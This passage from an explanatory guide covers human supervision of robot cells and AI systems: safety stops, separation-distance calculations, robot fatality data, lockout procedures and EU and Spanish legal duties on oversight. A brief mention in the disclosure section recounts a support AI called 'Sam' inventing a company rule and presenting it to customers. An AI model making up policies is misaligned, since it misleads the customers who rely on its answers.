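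3. **Try the ratio with a simulated common fault.** The factory could stop all of an operator's robots at once, without warning her, at a time when lost production does little harm. It then measures how long the last robot waits and whether she finds the common cause. The shop can run an exercise with test chats that all escalate within ten minutes. If the last wait exceeds a limit set beforehand, the operator needs fewer robots, a better display or a colleague who can help at short notice.

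4. **Decide what happens during the wait.** A robot can hold still in a safe position while the machine tool works through a small stock of blanks. An AI agent should stop taking actions, tell the customer how long a person will take and offer a call back. The screen can also suggest an order. If one robot needs ten minutes and four need one minute each, starting with the long repair costs 60 robot-minutes of lost production, and leaving it until last costs only 24. Anything that could hurt someone or can't be undone comes first, whatever its length.

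5. **Compare ratios before expanding.** The factory can give operators seven robots in some weeks and nine in others, in random order, and compare good housings per hour, waiting times and errors late in the shift. It should repeat the comparison when the robots, the parts or the software change, because a ratio that suited last year's faults may be too high or too low for this year's.

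## Stopping, entering and restarting robot cells safely

An operator who supervises seven robots is probably looking elsewhere when one of them endangers a colleague, but she couldn't prevent the collision even if she were watching only that one. If the colleague walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while its arm swings towards him at 1 metre a second, a gap of one metre closes in less than 0.4 seconds, before she can reach the stop button.

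Factories therefore leave this part of control to safety-rated functions. These are stops and limits that engineers design so that a likely fault in a sensor, wire or program stops the robot instead of leaving people unprotected. People still make the slower decisions, such as when to stop a robot that behaves oddly, who may enter the cell, what went wrong and when to restart. They need protection during that work too, because most recorded robot-related deaths in the United States happened during maintenance.

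### Stops and limits

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished cell with its tools, parts and safeguards. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) counts more than 20 required safety functions in the 2025 edition of Part 1, compared with a few in the 2011 edition. She expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027. Nelson Shea works for the robot maker Universal Robots and has chaired the committee behind the standard. A cell doesn't need a fence if scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions protect people.

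Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2011 edition did not address collaborative robots. In 2016, ISO published a separate specification for them, ISO/TS 15066, which set limits on force, pressure and speed. The 2025 edition includes this material in the standard itself.

These are the functions that matter most to people who work near a robot:

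| Function | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Dangerous motion stops until someone resets the button and restarts the cell |
| Protective stop | A gate switch, light curtain or scanner detects someone | The robot stops automatically |
| Monitored standstill | Sensors detect a person in the shared space | The robot holds still with its motors powered, and any movement causes an immediate stop |
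| Enabling device | A worker releases a handheld switch or squeezes it too hard | The robot stops, since it can move only while she holds the switch in its middle position |
| Speed and separation monitoring | A person comes too close for the robot's current speed | The robot slows down, then stops before contact |
| Power and force limiting | The robot touches someone or reaches a set limit | The robot keeps the contact too weak to injure |

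Someone has to press an emergency stop, so it comes too late for a collision that nobody foresaw. It helps when harm develops slowly or has already begun, for instance when a robot has trapped someone's arm. The cell also needs a way to free the arm, because a stopped robot may keep pressing on it. Workers must also have the authority to press the button without losing pay.

The enabling device is for people who work beside a moving robot, such as a programmer teaching it a new path. A frightened person may let go of the device or clench it, and either action stops the robot. The technical manual for inspectors from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives a top speed of 250 millimetres a second for such work. The low speed lets the programmer stop a wrong movement before the robot has gone far. If the programmer takes half a second to react, the robot travels about 12 centimetres before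 it begins to brake, compared with half a metre at 1 metre a second.

Power and force limiting allows contact between the robot and a worker. OSHA distinguishes between contact that traps a body part against something, such as a table, and contact that leaves it free to move away. The force limits are meant to prevent pain in both cases, and the robot must not strike the face, temples or throat. A robot usually has to move much more slowly than it could to stay within these limits, since doubling its speed quadruples the energy of an impact. An arm that is harmless with a padded gripper may cut someone when it carries a metal housing with sharp edges, so the factory has to measure forces and pressures for the whole application, including the tool and the part.

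Many cells combine the last two functions in the table. The robot runs fast when nobody is near and, as someone approaches, slows to a speed at which any contact would be within the limits.

### Working out the separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a calculated distance. If a person comes closer than this, the robot must already be braking. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* reproduces the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which adds up everything that can happen before the robot stands still:

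*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d* + allowances.

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the reaction time of the sensors and controls, *t*ₛ the time the robot needs to stop and *d* the distance it covers while braking. The allowances cover how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the cell doesn't measure the person's speed, the calculation uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second.

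Suppose the robot in the housing cell moves at 1 metre a second. The controls react in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot moves before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot moves while it brakes | | 0.15 m |
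| Allowances | | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person is about 1.1 metres away. If a supervisor replaced the automatic controls and needed one second to notice the person, decide and press a button, the distance would grow to 3.4 metres, assuming she was looking at the right robot.

The walking speed makes up more than half of the total, but it's only an assumption, and someone who runs or falls towards the robot will be faster. Both the person and the robot keep moving during the reaction time, so every extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres.

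A manufacturer's figures can understate the distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates about 24 centimetres for the UR10e, a collaborative robot, without the allowances for the person. It uses a speed of 5 metres a second, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. But a robot that braked evenly from that speed over 0.1 seconds would travel 25 centimetres rather than 5. The 4 milliseconds also cover only two cycles of the robot's controller and leave out the time a scanner needs. A factory should measure how long its robot takes to stop with its heaviest part, and repeat the measurement as the brakes wear.

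### What frequent stops cost

A larger separation distance lets the robot move faster, but more people cross it by accident. In this invented example, the robot brakes equally hard at every speed. Its fast movements take 12 seconds of a 40-second cycle at 2 metres a second, and each stop costs 20 seconds:

| Robot speed | Separation distance | Stops per hour | Cycle time | Housings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
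| 2 m/s | 2.1 m | 40 | 40 s | 70 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.6 m | 12 | 44 s | 76 |
| 1 m/s | 1.1 m | 4 | 52 s | 68 |

The middle speed produces the most housings, but people who are only walking past cause most of the 40 stops at the highest speed. If the factory moved the walkway and four stops an hour remained, the robot would produce 88 housings at the highest speed, more than in any row of the table.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the best zone from actual foot traffic. A camera records where people walk over several shifts and whether they are working at the cell or passing by. Software replays their paths against each possible zone, counts the stops that zone would have caused, and picks the zone with the smallest total loss from stops and reduced speed. One limitation is that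 people may walk differently once the zone has changed.

In one of two working cells, the method shortened the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The companies keep the underlying data confidential, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from the new zones. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a controller that adjusts the zone continuously. It cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone, but its developers assumed ideal sensing, which a factory is unlikely to match.

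The camera can't stop the robot or change the zone. A safety engineer reviews the proposal, and the existing scanner still protects people. If the camera misses someone, the advice gets worse, but the cell is as safe as before. The two companies allowed the trial only on this condition.

No other companies agreed to take part, partly because any change to an approved cell requires a new risk assessment. In a survey that Bajrami and colleagues cite, only 32% of German firms that install robots thought it worthwhile to reassess a collaborative cell already in operation. A badly chosen zone can therefore stay in place for years.

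Workers then have a reason to get around it. In the example, switching off the zone would raise output at the highest speed from 70 to 90 housings an hour, or 29%. A worker whose pay or reputation depends on output may tape over a sensor, especially if nearly every stop she has seen was a false alarm. OSHA names time pressure as a source of accidents and notes that it can come from employers or from workers themselves. Discipline alone won't remove that pressure, so a manager who finds a disabled sensor should also ask how often it stopped the robot and why, then move the walkway, adjust the zone or slow the robot.

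### Deaths and the work people were doing

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in 26 years by searching the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then reading each description to confirm that a robot was involved. In 32 of the deaths, the robot struck or otherwise touched the worker while moving under its own power.

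At least 24 of the people died during maintenance. Of the 17 whose task was recorded, 12 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are often short, unplanned jobs that begin when production has stopped and people want it to resume.

The census doesn't record how long people spend on maintenance, so it can't give the risk per hour. If maintenance took up 10% of the time people spent near robots, for example, an hour of maintenance would have been about 13 times as deadly as an hour of other work near robots.

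Maintenance is mentioned in the descriptions of 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. Some of this increase probably comes from better records, because the census allowed longer descriptions from 2011. There were seven to nine deaths in each period of about five years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, but the installation figures cover the whole world and the deaths only one country.

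Nonfatal injuries are far more common than fatal ones. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

Less is known about the safety of newer, collaborative robots. Most of the deaths that Layne found appear to involve traditional industrial robots. American injury records have no standard code for robots and little detail on how accidents happened, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. A lack of recorded accidents with collaborative robots is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

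### Robots and overall injury rates

Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues combined injury data from American workplaces with a measure of each local labour market's exposure to robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. That increase equals 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, according to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024).

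In an earlier version of the paper, Gihleb and colleagues estimated the reduction at about 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, and found no effect in sectors with few robots. This pattern makes it more likely that robots caused the change, since a general improvement in safety would have appeared in those sectors too. But the measure covers whole areas, so it can't show whether a particular robot cell is safe. Areas with more robots also had more mental health problems and more deaths related to drugs or alcohol. In Germany, greater exposure to robots went with less physically demanding work and less disability, with no clear effect on mental health.

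Other injuries may increase if the robots raise the pace of work. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found that warehouse robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 Amazon warehouses, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

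Severe injuries are those that keep someone off work, such as broken bones. Non-severe ones include strains that may put the worker on lighter duties. Robots took over much of the lifting and walking, but the remaining work became faster and more repetitive. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that some workers in robotic warehouses had to pick two to three times as many items as those in traditional ones. Non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as the winter holidays, which suggests that the pace was at least part of the cause.

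The total number of injuries rises if non-severe injuries were previously more than about half as common as severe ones, because a 77% increase in non-severe injuries then outweighs a 40% decrease in severe ones. A firm that counts only injuries with lost workdays would see only an improvement. Warehouse picking differs from looking after a robot cell, but a factory that speeds up its assemblers to match a robot could have the same problem. It should count strains and reassignments as well as absences, and compare them at different production rates.

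### A death in a die-casting cell

In 1984, NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, investigated a death at a plant that made die-cast metal parts. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, describe it as the first publicly documented robot-related death in the country, although Layne mentions an earlier one at a car plant in 1979.

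*Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes an accident involving a hydraulic robot that moved castings from a die-casting machine to a trimmer. The operator had 15 years' experience in die casting and had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He entered the cell without switching off the power or locking the system. The robot was still in automatic operation, and its rear end moved towards him and trapped him against a steel safety bar.

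OSHA describes what appears to be the same accident and names two likely causes. The guarding let a worker enter the cell without triggering a protective stop, and the bar stood where the robot could crush someone against it. The operator's experience and training did not protect him. An interlocked gate would have stopped the robot before he reached it, whether or not he was paying attention. More space behind the robot might have given him room to escape.

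The accident also shows why the separation distance has to cover every moving part. People watch the gripper because it does the work, but when an arm swings to one side, the counterweight or housing at its rear may swing the other way.

In other cases, the robot was standing still when the worker approached. A robot that is waiting for a signal can look exactly like one that is switched off. In one of OSHA's examples, a service worker cleaned a light sensor while the cell was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal the robot was waiting for, and the robot resumed its path and struck him. Layne recounts a death in which a driverless forklift restarted and crushed a person who was removing debris from it.

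### Entering and restarting a cell

A robot that has stopped must stay stopped until everyone has left the cell. An emergency stop isn't enough for repairs, because a colleague can reset it and it may leave compressed air in the system or an arm raised. A monitored standstill isn't enough for repairs either, because the motors still have power. It is suitable when a worker places a blank in the gripper while sensors monitor the whole shared space.

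For a jam in the housing cell, the procedure could look like this:

1. The operator stops the cell with its normal controls and reads the fault message from outside, since some information may disappear when the power goes off. If she can fix the problem from there, nobody has to enter.
2. Everyone who enters first isolates the electricity, compressed air and hydraulic supply and puts a personal lock on each switch. They release stored pressure and support any part that could fall. They then try to start the robot to make sure that it can't move.
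3. They remove the jammed blank and look for the cause, such as a worn gripper or a loose sensor. If the fault appears only when the robot moves, everyone except one trained worker leaves the cell. With the power back on, she uses manual mode, the enabling device and the low speed limit. Nobody can start the robot from another panel while she is inside.
4. They take out their tools, check behind the robot and leave. Each person removes only her own lock, so a remaining lock shows that someone may still be inside.
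5. One person with a clear view of the whole cell resets the safeguards and starts the robot from outside. Closing the gate must not start it. The first cycle runs slowly, and the operator checks the finished housing before normal production resumes.

Isolating the energy can take longer than the repair. Suppose the locks and checks take six minutes and removing a bent blank takes one. Ten jams a shift then take 70 minutes to clear with the full procedure and ten without it, so a worker who skips the locks appears much more productive. The factory should treat frequent jams as both a safety and a production problem. Straighter blanks would prevent the jams and save all 70 minutes, and a sensor that people can reach from outside the gate would remove one reason to enter.

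### When a learned model chooses the movements

A conventional robot repeats its programmed path as long as the parts and surroundings stay the same, so a worker can learn where the arm will go. A robot that runs on a learned policy may take a different path each time, and its movements may change again after retraining, so even a worker who has watched it for a month can't rely on that experience to predict where the arm will go.

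The safety functions must therefore work independently of the policy. The policy can choose any movement within fixed limits on speed, force and space, and a separate safety controller stops the robot if it reaches one of them. Engineers should calculate the separation distance from the highest speed and longest stopping distance these limits allow, even if the robot was much slower in every test. If the robot may touch people, engineers also need to test the most dangerous positions the limits allow.

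More elaborate methods let the robot work closer to people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that calculate everywhere the robot and a nearby person could reach. Such a robot can keep working when someone is about 20 centimetres away, but the system has to measure the person's position continuously.

When a robot cell uses a learned model to detect people, its safety depends on the model's slowest response. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the standards for safety-related control systems require validated worst-case processing times and allowances for hardware faults. If a detector normally needs 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes 0.4, the separation distance in the housing cell grows from 1.1 to 1.9 metres. Even the longer distance assumes that the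 model detects the person, so a certified scanner should still trigger the stop if the model misses someone.

After each retraining, the factory should check that the safety settings have not changed. OSHA recommends comparing checksums, short codes that change when the settings do. An unchanged checksum shows that the limits are still in place, but under the new policy the robot might reach into a space that people use or hold a sharp part at head height. The engineers should therefore review the risk assessment too. Retraining may also create duties under the EU's Machinery Regulation.

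Restarting also needs more care. After a person clears a jam, the policy may have to start from a half-loaded blank or an arm position that none of its training examples included. The operator can first move the arm to a known starting position with a conventional program at low speed, then remove the unfinished part and start the policy on a new cycle.

Walking robots, such as the humanoid that Figure tested at BMW, are harder to stop safely because they can fall over when they lose power. Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) excludes mobility hazards when a robot is integrated with a mobile platform. A factory that wants to use a humanoid near people therefore can't rely on Part 2 alone. It should ask the supplier how the robot stops, how far it could fall and how a worker can approach it afterwards, and keep people out of that area until the supplier has demonstrated all three.

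## Meeting legal duties on human control

The law may decide who has to supervise a robot or AI system, and what that person must be able to do. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act covers AI systems in general, its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions about people, and its *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, covers robots and other machines. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together.

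The duties depend on what the system does:

| System | Main duty on human control | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cell or other machine | Machinery Regulation: safe stops and restarts, and limits on what the machine may learn | 20 January 2027 |
| Driverless vehicle in a factory | Machinery Regulation: a working link to a supervisor | 20 January 2027 |
| Self-evolving AI that performs a safety function in a machine | Machinery Regulation: assessment by an outside body | 20 January 2027 |
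| The same AI, if high-risk | Extra requirements based on the AI Act | By 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI safety component in some other products, such as lifts | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that rates workers or assigns tasks by their behaviour | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Customer service chatbot | AI Act, Article 50: people must know it is an AI | 2 August 2026 |
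| Fully automated decision with serious effects on a person | GDPR, Article 22: a person must step in on request | Already applies |

### Machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, and a factory that builds a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer. If the factory's engineers assemble the arm, gripper and camera of the housing cell themselves, the factory can't leave compliance to the company that sold it the arm.

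A machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can work with varying degrees of autonomy must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must also prevent changes to settings that could create a hazard, whether the machine or an operator makes them, including during the learning phase. A robot in the housing cell may learn a better way to grip a blank, but not to exceed its speed limit. Fixed limits and a separate safety controller are a straightforward way to meet this requirement.

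The machine must also be able to record how its safety software makes decisions and keep these data available for a year. A log of the safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Under the Regulation, both records may be used only to prove to an authority that the machine complies, so a factory that wants to study how well its operators intervene should keep separate records.

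The ergonomic rules affect the supervisor's job more directly. Designers must reduce fatigue and stress as far as possible, and must consider principles such as avoiding a machine-determined work rate and "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A cell that is safe only if someone watches it closely for hours would be hard to defend under this rule. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

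A factory that retrains a robot can legally become its manufacturer if the retraining is a *substantial modification*, which can be physical or digital. The original manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A new policy that swings the arm towards a walkway might qualify if the factory has to add a scanner and alter the safety controls, but one that grips blanks more neatly would not. Before buying a robot that learns, a factory should ask which kinds of retraining the manufacturer's risk assessment covers.

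### Supervising driverless vehicles

The Regulation has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift, that performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. A supervisor monitors the machine remotely and only some of the time, which is supervision by exception. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and an alert when danger requires intervention.

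She may use this link only to stop the vehicle, start it or move it to a safe position, and only when its protective devices are working and she can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly (for example, by camera). The vehicle must still perform its safety functions itself while she gives orders, and it must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The Regulation sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, but these rules limit how many she can handle after a fault that affects them all. If the network fails, all the vehicles have to stop. If she then needs a minute to check the area around each of ten forklifts, the last one restarts ten minutes after the network returns. A factory should include this delay when it tests its ratio of vehicles to supervisors.

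### When AI in a machine is high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that certain EU laws cover, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

The Omnibus narrowed the first condition. A component now counts as a safety component only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

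A model that detects people and stops the arm is therefore a safety component, while the model that sorts good housings from scratched ones is not. The policy that moves the arm could fall into either category. If a separate controller keeps people safe whatever the policy does, there is a good argument that the policy's failure endangers nobody. That argument doesn't hold if the factory relies on the policy to avoid people.

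The second condition is harder to apply. According to a European Parliament summary, outside assessment is compulsory for safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. But the Machinery Regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a person detector that engineers train once and never change. A manufacturer should settle this with an assessment body before designing a cell around such a detector. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

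Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act no longer apply directly to AI in a machine, even if it is high-risk, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products that are mostly exempt from the Act. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, as well as its technical requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. These must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) accordingly describes the Regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

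The explanatory website *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, which is fair for the manufacturer's duties. But the Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which covers the firm that uses the system. For robots, the AI Act's duty to give supervisors authority and support could therefore be lost. Other EU law still requires employers to train workers and provide safe equipment, but a factory would do well to include the authority to stop a robot in the supervisor's job description.

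### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Articles 14 and 26 still apply directly to high-risk AI in products such as lifts and pressure equipment. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws offer enough protection to limit some of the Act's duties. It may limit the duties in Article 14 this way, but not those in Article 26.

They also apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including software that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks based on their individual behaviour or traits. A scheduler that uses each worker's own speed, as in the Lego experiment, could fall into this group, while one that uses the same standard times for everyone probably would not. A firm may therefore have more duties for its task-assignment software than for its robots.

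Emotion recognition is also on the list. The term covers software that infers anger from a caller's voice, but not software that reads only typed messages, because the definition requires biometric data. Employers may not use emotion recognition on their own staff except for medical or safety reasons, so a contact centre that analyses callers' voices must avoid analysing the worker's voice as well.

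Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 26 is addressed to the deployer, the firm that uses it. Their duties correspond roughly to the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose:

| Condition | What the AI Act requires | What it leaves to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The provider makes it possible to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. The deployer gives the overseer authority. | How quickly she must be able to act |
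| Epistemic access | The provider enables her to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and interpret outputs. The deployer chooses competent, trained people. | How much time she has for each case |
| Self-control | The provider enables her to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. | Breaks, shift length and number of cases |
| Fitting intentions | The deployer gives her the necessary support. | Whether she loses pay when she intervenes |

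The last two rows are the weakest. An inspector can understand automation bias and still miss defects after an hour at the screen. The wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities. A firm could therefore give a competent, trained supervisor formal authority but assign her more cases than she can read. An authority or court would have to decide whether that still counts as effective oversight.

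The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. Deployers who use the system at work must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

Older systems may be exempt from these duties. If a provider placed a model of scheduling software on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of any AI system, whatever its risk, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although since the Omnibus they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

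### Telling customers they are talking to an AI

Most customer service chatbots are not high-risk, because Annex III does not list answering questions about parcels and refunds. A chatbot that assesses whether a customer qualifies for a loan is high-risk, because the annex lists creditworthiness checks.

Article 50 is the main rule for ordinary chatbots. The provider must design the system so that people learn by the start of the conversation that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An online shop that develops its own AI agent is the provider. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

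A tool that only drafts replies for a worker probably doesn't trigger it, because the customer is dealing with the worker. This is less clear if the worker sends nearly every draft unread.

The duty also has limited effect. Cursor would have had to tell its customers that "Sam" was an AI, which might have made them more sceptical of the rule the AI invented. But disclosure would not have corrected the rule or given them a person to ask.

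### Rights to reach a person

Other laws determine whether customers can reach a person. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, such as insurance bought on a website. If the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot, consumers can ask for a person before they sign the contract and, in duly justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply these rules through their own laws from 19 June 2026, so details can vary by country.

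Spain's right to speak to a person covers more industries. *Ley 10/2025* (2025), a law on customer service, lets companies use bots but requires them to offer a person whenever the customer asks. It applies to large companies (those with more than 250 workers or a high turnover) and to providers of basic services such as water, energy and transport (Tirant, 2025). Earlier rules for particular sectors, especially finance and telecommunications, take precedence. The law came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt (KPMG, 2026).

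Spanish advisers describe the waiting-time rule differently. Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026) gives an average of less than three minutes for phone calls, while Monlex (2026) advises companies to answer 95% of calls within three minutes. A company can meet either target and miss the other. If 95 callers wait one minute and five wait an hour, the company meets the 95% target, but the average wait is almost four minutes. If 80 callers wait one minute and 20 wait ten, the average is 2.8 minutes, but only 80% of calls are answered within three minutes. A company should check the official text and, if in doubt, meet both targets. Monlex also recommends letting customers switch from a bot to a person at the start and at any later point.

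In any industry, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

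Refusing a $10 refund is probably not significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but refusing a loan usually is. Having a worker approve every output without looking doesn't exempt a decision from the article, because European data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as part of a separate reform, so firms should check its current text.

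The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US federal bill, would require companies to disclose the use of AI in customer service and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it in July 2025. Companies should check whether it has become law before planning around it. California's 15-minute rule takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

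A company can also be liable for what its chatbot tells customers even where no law on AI applies. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,640 and applied on time, but Air Canada refused to give him the reduction.

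He sent the airline a screenshot. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the difference. The case went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. The tribunal noted that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know one part of the site was more reliable than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. In February 2024, it ordered Air Canada to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest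 and fees.

Other courts don't have to follow the decision. It rests on the Canadian law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires reasonable reliance, so a customer who persuades a chatbot to sell him a car for a dollar would have a much weaker case. Air Canada provided little evidence about how its chatbot worked, and a company that could show careful testing might do better. The decision concerned wrong information, not mistaken actions such as an AI agent cancelling a flight, and it created no right to speak to a person.

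Even so, a company would be unwise to rely on blaming its chatbot. The case also shows the harm in having people review mistakes they have no power to correct. Someone at Air Canada had seen the error, and a refund at that point would have ended the dispute.

### The objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. They follow bad advice from algorithms, overrule good advice and often can't tell the two apart. Requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and lets the agency and the developer blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

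Green writes about governments, but a factory could do the same. Suppose it buys an inspection model that misses too many defects, so it adds a human inspector to satisfy its customers. If she has two seconds to check each housing, she can't find the defects the model missed, but her name is on every inspection record. The factory has made its product look safer and found someone to blame without catching more defects.

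The experiments in earlier sections support part of his argument, because human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI working alone. But they don't support giving up on oversight, since the workers at Siemens who saw heatmaps corrected nearly all of the AI's errors. The results depended on the reviewer, the task and what the screen showed, and a law can't guarantee any of these by requiring a person to be present.

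A better rule would require evidence that oversight works. Green proposes something similar, in which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show empirical support for the planned oversight before using it. The public could then review that justification. For the inspection station, the evidence could be how often inspectors correct the system's errors and how often they wrongly override it, measured at normal working speed.

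Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, which an authority could test. But neither article requires a firm to compare results with and without the overseer. The Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, so a fine would go to the firm, not the supervisor. Nothing in the two articles stops the firm from disciplining the supervisor afterwards, though.

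Serious errors may be too rare for a small firm to measure, which would make an evidence rule hard to meet. The firm could instead plant errors and test whether its supervisors catch them. If that isn't possible, it should assess the risk that would remain if nobody supervised the system, and not use the system if that risk is unacceptable.

### Standards on human oversight

Technical standards could specify what evidence is enough. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a firm that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

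The harmonised standards for the AI Act are late, and EU lawmakers gave this as a main reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties in the Omnibus. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been working on a draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Machine manufacturers will be able to use the AI Act standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own for high-risk AI.

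In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable, including how control passes between a person and a system. They have also been drafting ISO/IEC 42105, a guide to human oversight. These documents can help a firm design how a person takes over from a system or train a supervisor, but following them doesn't create a presumption that the firm complies with EU law. A supplier that advertises compliance with an ISO standard on oversight should still be able to show which legal requirements its system meets and how it tested for them.

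## Keeping supervision effective after launch

A supervisor who has all the training and authority the law requires on her first day may be unable to take over from the machine two years later. Her skills fade if the machine does nearly all the work, and she may stop intervening if doing so lowers her pay or annoys her manager. The firm therefore has to protect her ability to intervene and periodically test whether she still does.

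### Loss of practice

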